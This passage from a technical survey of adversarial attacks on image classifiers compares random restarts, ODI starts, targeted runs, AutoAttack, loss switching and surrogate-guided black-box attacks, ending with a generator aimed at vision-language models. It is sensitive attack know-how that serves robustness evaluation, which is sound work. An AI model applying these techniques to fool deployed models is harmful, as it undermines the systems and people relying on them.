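| Similarity of gradients at the end points | 0.94 | 0.88 |

ODI starts are about 1.5 times as far apart in pixels as uniform starts, but 17 times as far apart in logits. The linear calculation predicts a factor of 24, which is reasonably close for such a crude model. The random weights produce this variety. Without them, two ordinary PGD steps from a uniform start give a logit distance of only 0.43, because every run increases the same loss.

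Much of the spread disappears during the attack. By the end of the PGD runs, the ODI points are less than twice as far apart in logits as the uniform ones, so most ODI runs probably return to a few familiar regions. But the attack needs only one successful run, so a minority of unusual runs can be enough. In the paper's example of 100 runs on one image, the uniform starts all had a margin loss near −1, and most of their runs failed. The ODI starts had widely varying losses, and some of their runs succeeded.

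Logit distance is useful only for comparing starts on the same model, because doubling all of a model's logits doubles the distance without changing any predictions. A shift that raises all ten logits equally also counts as distance, though it can't bring the classifier closer to an error.

### Results with equal compute

The final version of the paper compares the two kinds of start using the same total number of steps, so the two ODI steps replace two PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, for instance, a 20-step run with ODI consists of two ODI steps and 18 PGD steps. Both attacks use the margin loss and 20 restarts.

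| Adversarially trained model | ε | Steps × restarts | Uniform starts | ODI starts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's network | 0.3 | 40 × 20 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's network | 8/255 | 20 × 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 1.61 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 with denoising layers | 4/255 | 50 × 20 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.2 |

The first two rows use the full test sets of 10,000 images, so the difference on CIFAR-10 is 161 images. The ImageNet row uses 1,000 images, and the difference is 12 images. In the first version of the paper, the two ODI steps were in addition to the PGD steps, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 90.06% on MNIST and 44.32% on CIFAR-10.

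The uniform baseline on CIFAR-10 may have been weak. Chiang and colleagues listed 45.21% for this network with only ten restarts of 20 steps. If both papers attacked the same copy of the network, a better-tuned uniform attack would have removed about half of ODI's advantage. ODI's result is more impressive when compared with the tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues, which needed 180,000 gradient evaluations per surviving image to reach 44.51%. ODI reached a slightly lower figure with 400.

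On MNIST, ODI's gain over uniform initialization is about ten images in 10,000, and repeated trials of the ODI attack alone varied by about half that much. The gain is small even though more images were breakable, since a longer attack later reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.13%. ODI closed about 5% of the gap between the uniform result and that figure, compared with nearly 80% of the equivalent gap on CIFAR-10.

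Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST models are less nonlinear than the others, so that differences in pixels carry over better to the logits. In the gradient measurements of Gowal and colleagues, however, Mądry's MNIST network was the less linear one. Greater nonlinearity would also explain the small gain, since uniform starts on that network already lead to different peaks and ODI has less to add. Two steps of 0.3 are also very coarse on a curved surface, because each can overshoot the region where the gradient of w · f is accurate. For longer attacks on MNIST, Tashiro and colleagues switched to 50 ODI steps of 0.05.

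The first version also reports targeted attacks. On the denoising ImageNet network, here with ε = 16/255, ODI raised the success rate from 30.9% to 36.5%. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10 (23.67% to 23.87%) and MNIST (1.63% to 1.66%). The paper attributes the large gain on ImageNet to its 1,000 classes. Because a targeted attack has the same target class from every start, the gain also suggests that the surface has several peaks for that class.

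ODI also works with attacks other than PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the model, so a lower average distance is better. With ten restarts, ODI starts reduced the average from 0.712 to 0.669 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.562 to 1.377 on the denoising ImageNet network. On MNIST they increased it slightly, from 2.218 to 2.238, and much more when the attack was targeted, from 2.964 to 3.395. Tashiro and colleagues suspect gradient masking, which Mądry and colleagues had already reported for ℓ2 attacks on this network. ODI needs useful gradients both to choose the start and to attack from it.

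### Why the first restart can be worse

With only one restart, ODI sometimes fails on more images than a uniform start does. Tashiro and colleagues explain that a random direction isn't always useful and can lead to a poor local optimum. ODI also uses up steps. On CIFAR-10, only 18 PGD steps remain after it, and a pixel that starts at the wrong end of its interval needs eight of them, at 2/255 each, to reach the other end.

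On a nearly linear model, the per-restart success probability p is close to 0 or 1 for uniform starts. ODI lowers p a little on the easy images and raises it on some of the others. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 450 are unbreakable, 530 always break with uniform starts, and the remaining 20 never do. Suppose also that ODI breaks each of the 530 with probability 0.97 and each of the 20 with probability 0.2.

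| Restarts | Accuracy with uniform starts | Expected accuracy with ODI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 47.0% | 45.0% |

These numbers are invented, but the measured curves have the same shape, with ODI sometimes behind at the first restart and ahead after more restarts. An evaluator who can run the attack only once per image has little reason to use ODI.

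The number and size of ODI steps make almost no difference on an ordinary adversarially trained model. Tashiro and colleagues tried between 2 and 16 steps, with step sizes from ε/8 to ε, on their CIFAR-10 network. The network's average accuracy after 20 restarts stayed between 44.41% and 44.47%, and repeats of a single setting differed by more than that, up to 0.12 points. Every combination let a pixel cross its whole permitted range, so the test does not cover starts that stay near the image.

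### Longer runs and the claim of 50 times less compute

The tuned version of the attack changes more than the starting point. On CIFAR-10 it runs ten ODI steps followed by 140 PGD steps, with a step size that starts at 8/255 and falls to a tenth and then a hundredth of that. On MNIST it runs 50 ODI steps followed by 950 steps with the Adam optimizer.

| Network | Tuned ODI attack | Steps × restarts | Best earlier attack | Steps × restarts |
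|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 44.00% | 150 × 20 | 44.03% | 1000 × 180 |
| MNIST, Mądry | 88.13% | 1000 × 1000 | 88.21% | 1000 × 1800 |

On CIFAR-10, the paper compares ODI with MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues that targets each wrong class in turn. The paper says that ODI needs 50 times less computation. MultiTargeted uses 180,000 gradient evaluations per image and ODI uses 3,000, which is a factor of 60. In the first version of the paper, ODI used 160 steps per run instead of 150, which gives a factor of 56, so the claim of 50 was probably rounded down cautiously and never updated.

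Either factor compares the budgets the two teams chose. MultiTargeted may have come close to 44.03% long before its 180th restart, in which case its real disadvantage is smaller. The two accuracies differ by three images in 10,000. The result is still good evidence that a few thousand gradient evaluations used well can replace a much larger number used poorly, but the falling step size explains part of it. When Tashiro and colleagues used MultiTargeted's directions to choose the starts for PGD, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly further than with ODI, to 44.33% against 44.45%, so the direction of the starts can matter as much as their variety.

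### A different ranking of defences

The strongest argument for ODI in 2020 was a comparison of attacks on six published CIFAR-10 defences. Tashiro and colleagues attacked each defence at ε = 8/255 with one uniform run, 20 uniform restarts and 20 ODI restarts.

| Defence | One uniform run | 20 uniform restarts | 20 ODI restarts | Fall from uniform to ODI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT (uses unlabelled images) | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% | 4.50 |
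| Carmon and colleagues' network | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% | 0.84 |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% | 16.97 |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% | 2.27 |
| YOPO (faster adversarial training) | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% | 1.98 |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% | 2.19 |

Uniform restarts left the order of the defences unchanged. With ODI, feature scattering dropped from third place to last, and Carmon and colleagues' network overtook UAT. Feature scattering had also lost the most from uniform restarts, 3.20 points, while the others each lost less than one. An evaluator could have taken that drop as a warning, but had no reason to expect from it that ODI would take off another 17 points.

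Carmon and colleagues' restart curve had levelled off at 62.3%. The uniform attack here reached a lower figure with half as many steps per run, probably because of its loss and step size. ODI lowered the figure further, so the earlier plateau was a limit of Carmon and colleagues' attack.

### Later tests and failures

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, tested ODI independently by adding two ODI steps to three gradient attacks. They used 1,000 test images from each dataset and allowed each attack 2,000 model evaluations per image, divided between steps and restarts. On CIFAR-10, ODI lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points for every combination of attack and model except one whose robust accuracy was already zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The original paper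 found the same pattern, and ODI still helped on CIFAR-10 with a budget five times as large as in the equal-compute comparison.

ODI helped little against one of Schwinn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. The model used a defence that restricts the network's hidden features, and earlier work had found it robust to PGD but weak against stronger attacks. PGD reduced its accuracy to 27.1%, and PGD with ODI reduced it to 25.1%. Their own attack, which averages gradients from noisy points it has already visited, reduced it to 0.0% without ODI. The model had near-zero gradients or spikes in its loss surface of the kind that make a single gradient unreliable, so better starting points could not make up for poor directions at every later step.

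The widest test is from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They attacked 47 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and gave PGD and ODI four restarts of 25 steps each. They compared both with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks by Croce and Hein, and with an attack of their own called A³. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

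| Defence | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.64% | 59.44% | 59.53% | 59.42% |
| Pre-training (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 56.43% | 55.32% | 54.92% | 54.76% |
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% | 34.00% |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
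| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

On most models, accuracy under ODI was 0.3 to 1.5 points lower than under PGD and less than a point higher than under AutoAttack, and ODI used roughly a tenth of AutoAttack's gradient evaluations. ODI did slightly better than AutoAttack on Carmon and colleagues' network. The exceptions are the models in the last four rows, where ODI found far more adversarial examples than PGD but still left accuracy 6 to 18 points too high. On the Regularization model, about one image in five appeared robust under ODI, but AutoAttack showed that almost none were.

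These models are also an exception to the finding that ODI's settings hardly matter. With five restarts of 30 steps and ten ODI steps instead of two, accuracy on Regularization fell from 19.73% to 9.99%, and on feature scattering from 42.91% to 38.68%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the extra ODI steps, but on ordinary models, changes of this size to the settings would have changed accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

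In the second row, A³ reached only 54.76% on the full test set, while Marius Mosbach's figure for the pre-trained network was 52.9% after 1,000 restarts on a smaller sample. Chance in that sample probably exaggerated the effect of the restarts.

### Directions learned from earlier successes

Liu and colleagues also asked which values of w lead to adversarial examples. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 models, recorded w for every successful run, and averaged the weights of the true class and of the class the model ended up predicting. Neither average was near zero on any of the models, although both would have been if all directions were equally useful.

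For many of the models, the weights showed the expected bias, negative for the true class and positive for the eventual wrong class. On others, the successful starts had instead raised the true-class logit, and on some of these they had also lowered the logit of the eventual wrong class. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason. If the gradients near the image are misleading, first moving in the wrong direction may bring the run to a region where they are informative.

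Their adaptive version of ODI uses this bias. The first restart draws w at random, as before. The attack then adds up the w vectors of all successful runs and keeps only the sign of each entry. For later restarts, it draws the true-class weight from −0.5 to 0.1 if the recorded sign for that class is negative, or from −0.1 to 0.5 if it is positive. One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its recorded sign, and the remaining weights are still drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The directions remain partly random, which preserves some variety.

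As a control, the team reversed the learned directions. All three versions had five restarts of 30 steps.

| Defence | Reversed directions | Random directions (ODI) | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

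On the seven more ordinary models in this test, the best directions and deliberately bad ones differed by at most about half a point, and learning the directions gained less than 0.2 points over ODI. On Interpolation and Regularization, the difference between good and bad directions was 15 to 17 points. The choice of direction matters most on the models where an evaluator should already distrust a single gradient attack. A³ combines the learned directions with a rule for skipping images that seem unbreakable, so its average lead of about 0.1 points over AutoAttack can't be attributed to the starting points alone.

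An early form of this attack won a public contest in 2021 that drew more than 1,600 teams (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*). Attacks had to average fewer than 100 gradient evaluations per image. The winners ran ODI with biased directions and 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps. The third-placed team used plain two-step ODI, and the fourth-placed team proposed its own way of sampling starting points.

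The final scores, which are average error rates over 15 models, ranged from 51.104 for the winners to 50.887 for sixth place. Although ODI was popular among the leading teams, the runners-up came within 0.15 points of the winners, scoring 50.961 with a different loss function and a mix of targeted and untargeted runs.

### What evaluators use now

AutoAttack, rather than ODI, became the usual test for published results. Hein and the other founders of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, chose it as the benchmark's common test to avoid inflated claims. Its advantage is clearest on models like the last four in the comparison above, where a single kind of attack is unreliable whatever its starting points.

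Some later work tries to get variety within one run instead of between restarts. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) defines output diversity as how much the leading wrong class varies during an attack. Multiplying all the model's logits by a constant changes the distance between them but not this measure.

Their attack, ReACG, modifies the ACG attack described earlier. In ACG, the weight on the previous search direction sometimes reached about 500, which made successive directions almost identical. ReACG reduces that weight when it is too large. It also first checks whether to halve the step size 43% of the way through the run, rather than 22% as in ACG. Both changes increase the distance between successive points, which makes the leading wrong class vary more.

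Yamamura and colleagues tested ReACG on 30 robust models from RobustBench, including several large ImageNet models newer than ODI. ReACG found more adversarial examples than ACG and APGD (AutoAttack's improved form of PGD) on over 90% of the models. With the margin loss, ReACG reduced accuracy on the ten ImageNet models by 0.5 to 1.0 points more than APGD and 0.1 to 0.3 points more than ACG. The main exceptions were models that combine two networks, where APGD often did better.

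The team argues that ACG's approach saves time compared with ODI because it needs no restarts, but the experiments don't include ODI. An ODI start takes only two extra steps, and an evaluator could add one before ReACG as easily as before PGD. The work doesn't test whether the two kinds of variety would find different images on these newer models.

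## Changing the target class or the attack instead of the random start

ODI changes where a run starts but not its goal. An evaluator can instead vary the goal, usually by choosing a different wrong class for each run and pushing the image toward it. An evaluator can also vary the loss or the search method. AutoAttack varies all three.

### One target class per run

Gowal and colleagues call their version MultiTargeted. Each run replaces the margin loss with the gap for a single wrong class t:

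targeted loss = z_t − z_y

The targeted loss pushes the input toward a fixed class t even when another wrong class has a higher score, whereas the margin loss always uses the highest-scoring wrong class. Each run targets the next wrong class, and after C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes, the attack goes through the targets again from new random points. With ten classes, 180 runs give each of the nine targets 20 starts. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the predicted class is not the target.

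In the two-pixel toy example, ordinary PGD failed from (0.53, 0.38) because class 1 scored higher than class 2 there, although the attack could only reach class 2. A run that starts at the same point but targets class 2 succeeds. The gradient of z₂ − z₀ is (−8, 5) everywhere, so the run moves to (0.47, 0.44) and then to (0.41, 0.50), where the loss is +0.12 and the model predicts class 2. A run that targets class 1 fails from every start. Two targeted runs, one for each class, therefore always find an adversarial example for this image, whereas two ordinary runs from random starts find one about 71% of the time.

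A full round takes 999 runs on a model with 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues allow a shorter version that targets only the T wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. This saves computation but can leave out the only class for which the attack would succeed. In the toy image, class 1 has a slightly higher logit than class 2 before any change, so an attack with T = 1 would target only class 1 and always fail.

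### The guarantee for a linear model

Suppose the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the perturbation ball, and the set of allowed inputs is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls do). Gowal and colleagues proved that C − 1 targeted runs then always find the point with the highest margin loss. If the loss there is positive, the point is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists.

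The proof starts with one target, for which the gap z_t − z_y is linear because it is the difference of two linear functions. If some point in the set has a higher value than the current one, the line between them stays inside the set and the gap rises steadily along it. A run therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one, and with enough suitable steps it reaches the global maximum from any start. The margin loss is the largest of the C − 1 gaps, so its maximum is the maximum of one of them, and a full round of targets covers every gap.

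Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee even on a linear model, as the one-dimensional example shows. If targeted runs against every other class failed on a linear model, that would prove that the image is robust, which no number of failed random restarts can do.

Real networks satisfy the linearity condition only approximately, and the guarantee does not hold when the condition fails. It also matters whether the set of allowed inputs is convex. Gowal and colleagues constructed two examples in which it is not. The examples differ only by a slight shift of the input, yet ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed in one and MultiTargeted in the other.

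### Equal-cost results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Gowal and colleagues gave the two attacks the same number of gradient evaluations. They tuned regular PGD for each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, so the comparison probably favours regular PGD slightly. All runs had 1,000 steps.

| Network | Gradient evaluations per surviving image | Regular PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
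| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 180,000 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, same size | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

On both CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted found more adversarial examples than hundreds of regular restarts, even with one run per target. On Mądry's MNIST network, regular PGD succeeded on 22 more images in 10,000 at the larger budget, and MultiTargeted needed about nine times as much computation to match regular PGD's 88.49%.

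Gowal and colleagues attribute the contrast to how close each network is to linear. In their gradient measurements, described earlier, the CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear and Mądry's MNIST network was much less so.

CIFAR-10 and MNIST differ in many other ways, including the size of ε, so the two datasets alone are weak evidence for this explanation. The smaller MNIST network is better evidence because it was more nearly linear than the two larger ones and was the only one of the three on which MultiTargeted won, but three networks is still a small sample.

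A short calculation shows why curvature can reverse the result. Suppose an attack can reach only one of nine wrong classes. A regular PGD run succeeds with probability p, and a run that targets the reachable class succeeds with probability q. MultiTargeted aims only 20 of its 180 runs at that class, so it fails with probability (1 − q)^20, while 180 runs of regular PGD fail with probability (1 − p)^180.

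| Loss surface | p | q | Success of 180 regular runs | Success of MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | 0.001 | 0.9 | 16% | almost 100% |
| Curved | 0.02 | 0.1 | 97% | 88% |

These probabilities are invented. When both are small, MultiTargeted does better if q is more than about nine times p. On a nearly linear model q is close to 1, which is well over nine times p on the images that regular PGD tends to miss. On a curved model even the right target has several peaks, so using eight of every nine runs on hopeless targets becomes a bigger drawback.

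On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, a standard ResNet-152 and the version with denoising layers appeared to differ in robustness under regular PGD, but they were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. With at least two targets, MultiTargeted was a stronger attack than regular PGD on all three ImageNet networks tested.

### How AutoAttack uses restarts

AutoAttack varies the target, the loss and the search rule together. Croce and Hein define it as four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

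| Attack | Runs per image | Search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | Gradient steps, no target |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | 9 | Gradient steps toward one wrong class per run |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | Smallest change that reaches one wrong class per run |
| Square Attack | 1 | Up to 5,000 random changes, no gradients |

Each gradient-based run has 100 steps, and the nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores at the original image. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the DLR loss, so it avoids the rounding problem that can stop cross-entropy attacks.

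Descriptions of AutoAttack disagree about restarts because the paper itself is inconsistent. Its introduction mentions five restarts for each of the three gradient-based attacks, but the section that defines the attack specifies no random restarts for the cross-entropy attack and nine targets for the other two. The introduction's figure is probably left over from an earlier version. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) point out in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the official code offers no way to turn off the random start, so "no restarts" here still means one run from a random point.

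Croce and Hein chose targets after comparing them with five random restarts of the untargeted attacks. These are some of the results for APGD with the DLR loss:

| Network | Five random restarts | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
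| MNIST, Mądry | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Nine targeted runs gave lower accuracy than five runs from random starts on 35 of the 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but took 80% more computation. On most adversarially trained networks, four more random restarts would lower accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most, so targeting must account for most of the larger differences. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks despite its extra runs. This agrees with the results of Gowal and colleagues.

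Square Attack makes up for this weakness on MNIST. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 88.56%, 2 points lower than either form of APGD in AutoAttack. It also did better than the gradient attacks on a CIFAR-10 defence whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, reducing accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for targeted APGD. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack ten restarts and twice as many queries per run, and accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The full AutoAttack had reduced accuracy only to 18.50%, so combining different attacks had not made random restarts redundant.

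For another CIFAR-10 defence, the choice of loss mattered far more than the starting point. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the untargeted DLR attack reduced it to 0.49% and the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from changing the loss rather than from targeting. More restarts with cross-entropy would probably have made little difference.

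*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustBench still ranks models by AutoAttack. Its rankings therefore rely mainly on changes of target, loss and search method, with very little repetition from random starts. The paper also measures how much computation AutoAttack needs on 30 robust models. In the ℓ∞ tests, the average ranged from 183 to 6,691 forward and backward passes per image. The least robust models need the least computation because AutoAttack skips the remaining attacks on an image once one succeeds.

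### Variety within a single run

Every new restart, random or targeted, discards the point that the last run reached. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, objected that random restarts multiply the cost and that targeted ones scale badly as the number of classes grows. They proposed steering one run more carefully. Their attack, GAMA, applies the margin loss to the model's class probabilities and adds a second term:

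λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here f gives the class probabilities, and the term grows as the model's output moves in any direction away from its output on the original image. The term's gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most, so it acts somewhat like momentum. The weight λ shrinks to zero during the run, and the remaining steps maximize only the margin loss.

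Antoniou and colleagues used a simpler method that changes the loss partway through a run. Their three-stage version maximizes the cross-entropy loss, then the margin loss, then the DLR loss, and each stage continues from where the previous one ended. With 100 steps in total, it was stronger than the best single-loss attack on all 25 robust models they tested.

They also separated the benefit of using two losses from the benefit of continuing the same run. On 15 CIFAR-10 models, they compared three ways to spend 100 steps, always starting at the unchanged image:

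| Attack | Average change in measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Better of two 100-step runs, each with one loss | baseline |
| Two separate 50-step runs, one per loss | 0.77 points lower |
| One run that switches loss after 50 steps | 1.05 points lower |

Nearly three quarters of the gain came from using two losses, and an evaluator can get that part by running each loss separately. Continuing from the first stage added 0.28 points on average and helped on every model. But the losses have to be different enough. Switching from the margin loss to the closely related DLR loss changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points compared with the margin loss alone.

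Random restarts added little to these attacks. With a step size that falls during the run, going from one run of the three-stage attack to five lowered accuracy by 0.10 points on average and by at most 0.18, with five times the computation. Five runs of GAMA also lowered accuracy by 0.10 points on average, though on three of the 15 models accuracy was slightly higher than with one run. The single run and the five runs used different starting points, so differences this small may be partly due to chance. The test also doesn't compare loss switching with ordinary restarts using equal computation.

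The conjugate-gradient attacks ACG and ReACG also benefited from restarts, despite the variety within each run. Yamamura and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they added uniform random starts to both attacks, and ReACG remained the stronger of the two. In runs of 400 steps or more, however, ACG overtook ReACG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though ReACG stayed ahead on ImageNet at every length up to 1,000 steps.

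### Choosing between random and designed restarts

Random restarts require no assumption about which classes are within reach or how the model curves, but many of them repeat earlier work. Targeted restarts avoid that repetition when the model is nearly linear. Scionis and colleagues had an algorithm choose between the two, using a pool of attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model. Most of the attacks could restart from five random points, and all could aim at nine target classes. The algorithm repeatedly added whichever computation improved the results most per query, on average over 17 models. A query is one forward or one backward pass, so a gradient evaluation counts as two.

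With a budget of 12,000 queries per image, the algorithm divided the computation as follows. The rest went to each attack's first, untargeted run.

| Norm | Queries for random restarts | Queries for targeted runs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (number of changed values) | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 8,700 | 100 |

The ℓ∞ row and the CIFAR-10 results above, where targets clearly beat random restarts, come from different kinds of test, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The algorithm searched for small adversarial changes across the whole range of perturbation sizes, including sizes at which a model may be far from linear, while the earlier tests counted successes at one fixed ε. It also could not give a lower-ranked target more queries than a higher-ranked one, so it had to spend queries on the first target before it could reach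 a more useful fourth or fifth. Its random restarts were spread over three attack configurations, which already varied the loss and search rule somewhat.

At the usual ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack with its nine targets was still slightly stronger than the mixture dominated by random restarts, leaving accuracy 0.2 points lower on average on 13 models that the algorithm had not seen. In the ℓ2 tests, where the mixture used both kinds of restart heavily, it beat AutoAttack by 1.5 points. The attacks themselves also differ, so neither gap measures the effect of restarts alone.

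An evaluator who doesn't know how linear a model is can use both targeted and ordinary runs. Gowal and colleagues added one ordinary margin-loss run to each round of nine targets, which increased computation by about 11%. This lowered accuracy from 44.05% to 44.03% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and from 88.43% to 88.36% on the MNIST network. Regular PGD had reached 88.21% on the MNIST network, so the added run closed only about a third of the gap, and one ordinary run in ten is evidently too few for a model that nonlinear.

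## Starting points taken from other models or earlier attacks

The restarts described so far mostly treat each image as a new problem. But an attacker often has useful information before the first step, such as the results of runs on other images, a similar model with visible gradients, or the statistics of the image itself. A start that uses this information can be much closer to an adversarial example. However, getting the information takes extra work, and several starts built from the same information may be too similar to work as restarts.

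### Directions that worked on other images

After its first restart, the version of ODI in Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) favours logit directions that have already led to adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues look for patterns in logit space because each logit stands for the same class for every image, whereas a good pixel change depends on the image.

They measured the effect on four CIFAR-10 defences, giving each attack five restarts of 100 steps per image:

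| Starting points | RLPE | Self-adaptive training | OAAT | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 60.77% | 54.38% | 51.74% | 55.00% |
| Uniform random | 60.65% | 54.29% | 51.50% | 52.98% |
| ODI | 59.74% | 53.49% | 51.13% | 38.56% |
| ODI with learned directions | 59.65% | 53.34% | 51.09% | 37.92% |

Five runs from the unchanged image should be identical, so the first row is effectively the result of a single run. On the first three models, uniform starts lowered accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.24 points more than starting from the unchanged image. Learned directions lowered it by another 0.41 to 1.00 points, but ODI's random directions account for 84% to 91% of that further drop. Learning the directions instead of choosing them at random added at most 0.15 points to the drop on these models and 0.64 points on feature scattering.

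Liu and colleagues also added the learned directions to the attack that starts at the unchanged image. On the first three models, accuracy was within 0.02 points of the accuracy in the last row. The random noise at the beginning of ODI therefore has little effect, as expected from the linear calculation.

Recording the directions takes almost no computation. But the method uses only directions from successful attacks, so if the first restart finds no adversarial examples, later restarts have no recorded directions to use.

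### Surrogate models in black-box attacks

ODI needs the gradients of the model under attack, which a black-box attacker can't compute. *Diversity can be Transferred* proposes output-diversified sampling (ODS), which uses the gradients of a surrogate model instead. ODS picks a random logit direction, as ODI does, and scales the surrogate's gradient for that direction to length 1. Moving the image along this scaled gradient should also change the target model's output. Many black-box attacks draw a random direction at every step. ODS can supply these directions instead, so it guides the whole search and not only its start.

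One such attack is SimBA, which submits one image per query to the hidden model and receives the model's scores. It adds or subtracts a small pattern in the image and keeps the change if the loss rises. The original version takes its patterns from a fixed set of waves. Tashiro and colleagues replaced these with ODS directions from four surrogate models and attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 300 ImageNet photographs.

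| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median ℓ2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, any wrong class | 100.0% | 909 | 2.95 |
| SimBA with ODS, any wrong class | 100.0% | 242 | 1.40 |
| SimBA, chosen wrong class | 97.0% | 7,114 | 7.00 |
| SimBA with ODS, chosen wrong class | 98.3% | 3,503 | 3.55 |

The changes are probably smaller because SimBA builds them from many small patterns, and a search that uses fewer patterns stays closer to the original image.

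ODS helped even more when the attacker could see only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack begins with a misclassified image and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. After 10,000 queries, the median distance from the original was 4.30 with random directions and 0.57 with ODS. The better of two newer attacks that don't use surrogate models reached a median distance of 1.79.

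The surrogate has to be a trained network. ODS samples were about ten times as far apart in the hidden model's outputs as Gaussian noise of the same size (0.79 against 0.07) when the surrogate was a trained VGG19, but they were not diverse when the surrogates were randomly initialized networks. The surrogate doesn't need to be trained on the same classes as the hidden model. Tashiro and colleagues trained five surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those in the test, and the Boundary Attack still reached a median distance of 0.98.

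A surrogate trained in the wrong way can be worse than none. Tashiro and colleagues ran SimBA against an adversarially trained network with different surrogates:

| Surrogate | Success rate | Average queries | Median ℓ2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 2,824 | 6.38 |
| Ordinary network | 80.0% | 4,337 | 10.15 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.0% | 1,066 | 4.93 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 | 5.62 |

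The ordinary network's directions wasted queries because changes that affect it often have little effect on a robust model. Using both surrogates took 22% more queries than using the better one alone, a modest increase for an attacker who doesn't know how the hidden model was trained.

An attacker can also run a complete white-box attack on a surrogate model and start the black-box search from the result. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports that starting from the result of a PGD attack on a surrogate significantly improved its hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted class.

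### A trained generator

A surrogate attack still has to search for a perturbation for each image separately. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a network called SPARK to propose a perturbation directly, and a gradient attack then refines it. They attack vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and aim to make a hidden model describe a source image as if it showed a chosen target image. To do this, they use surrogate image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and change the source image until its numbers resemble the target's.

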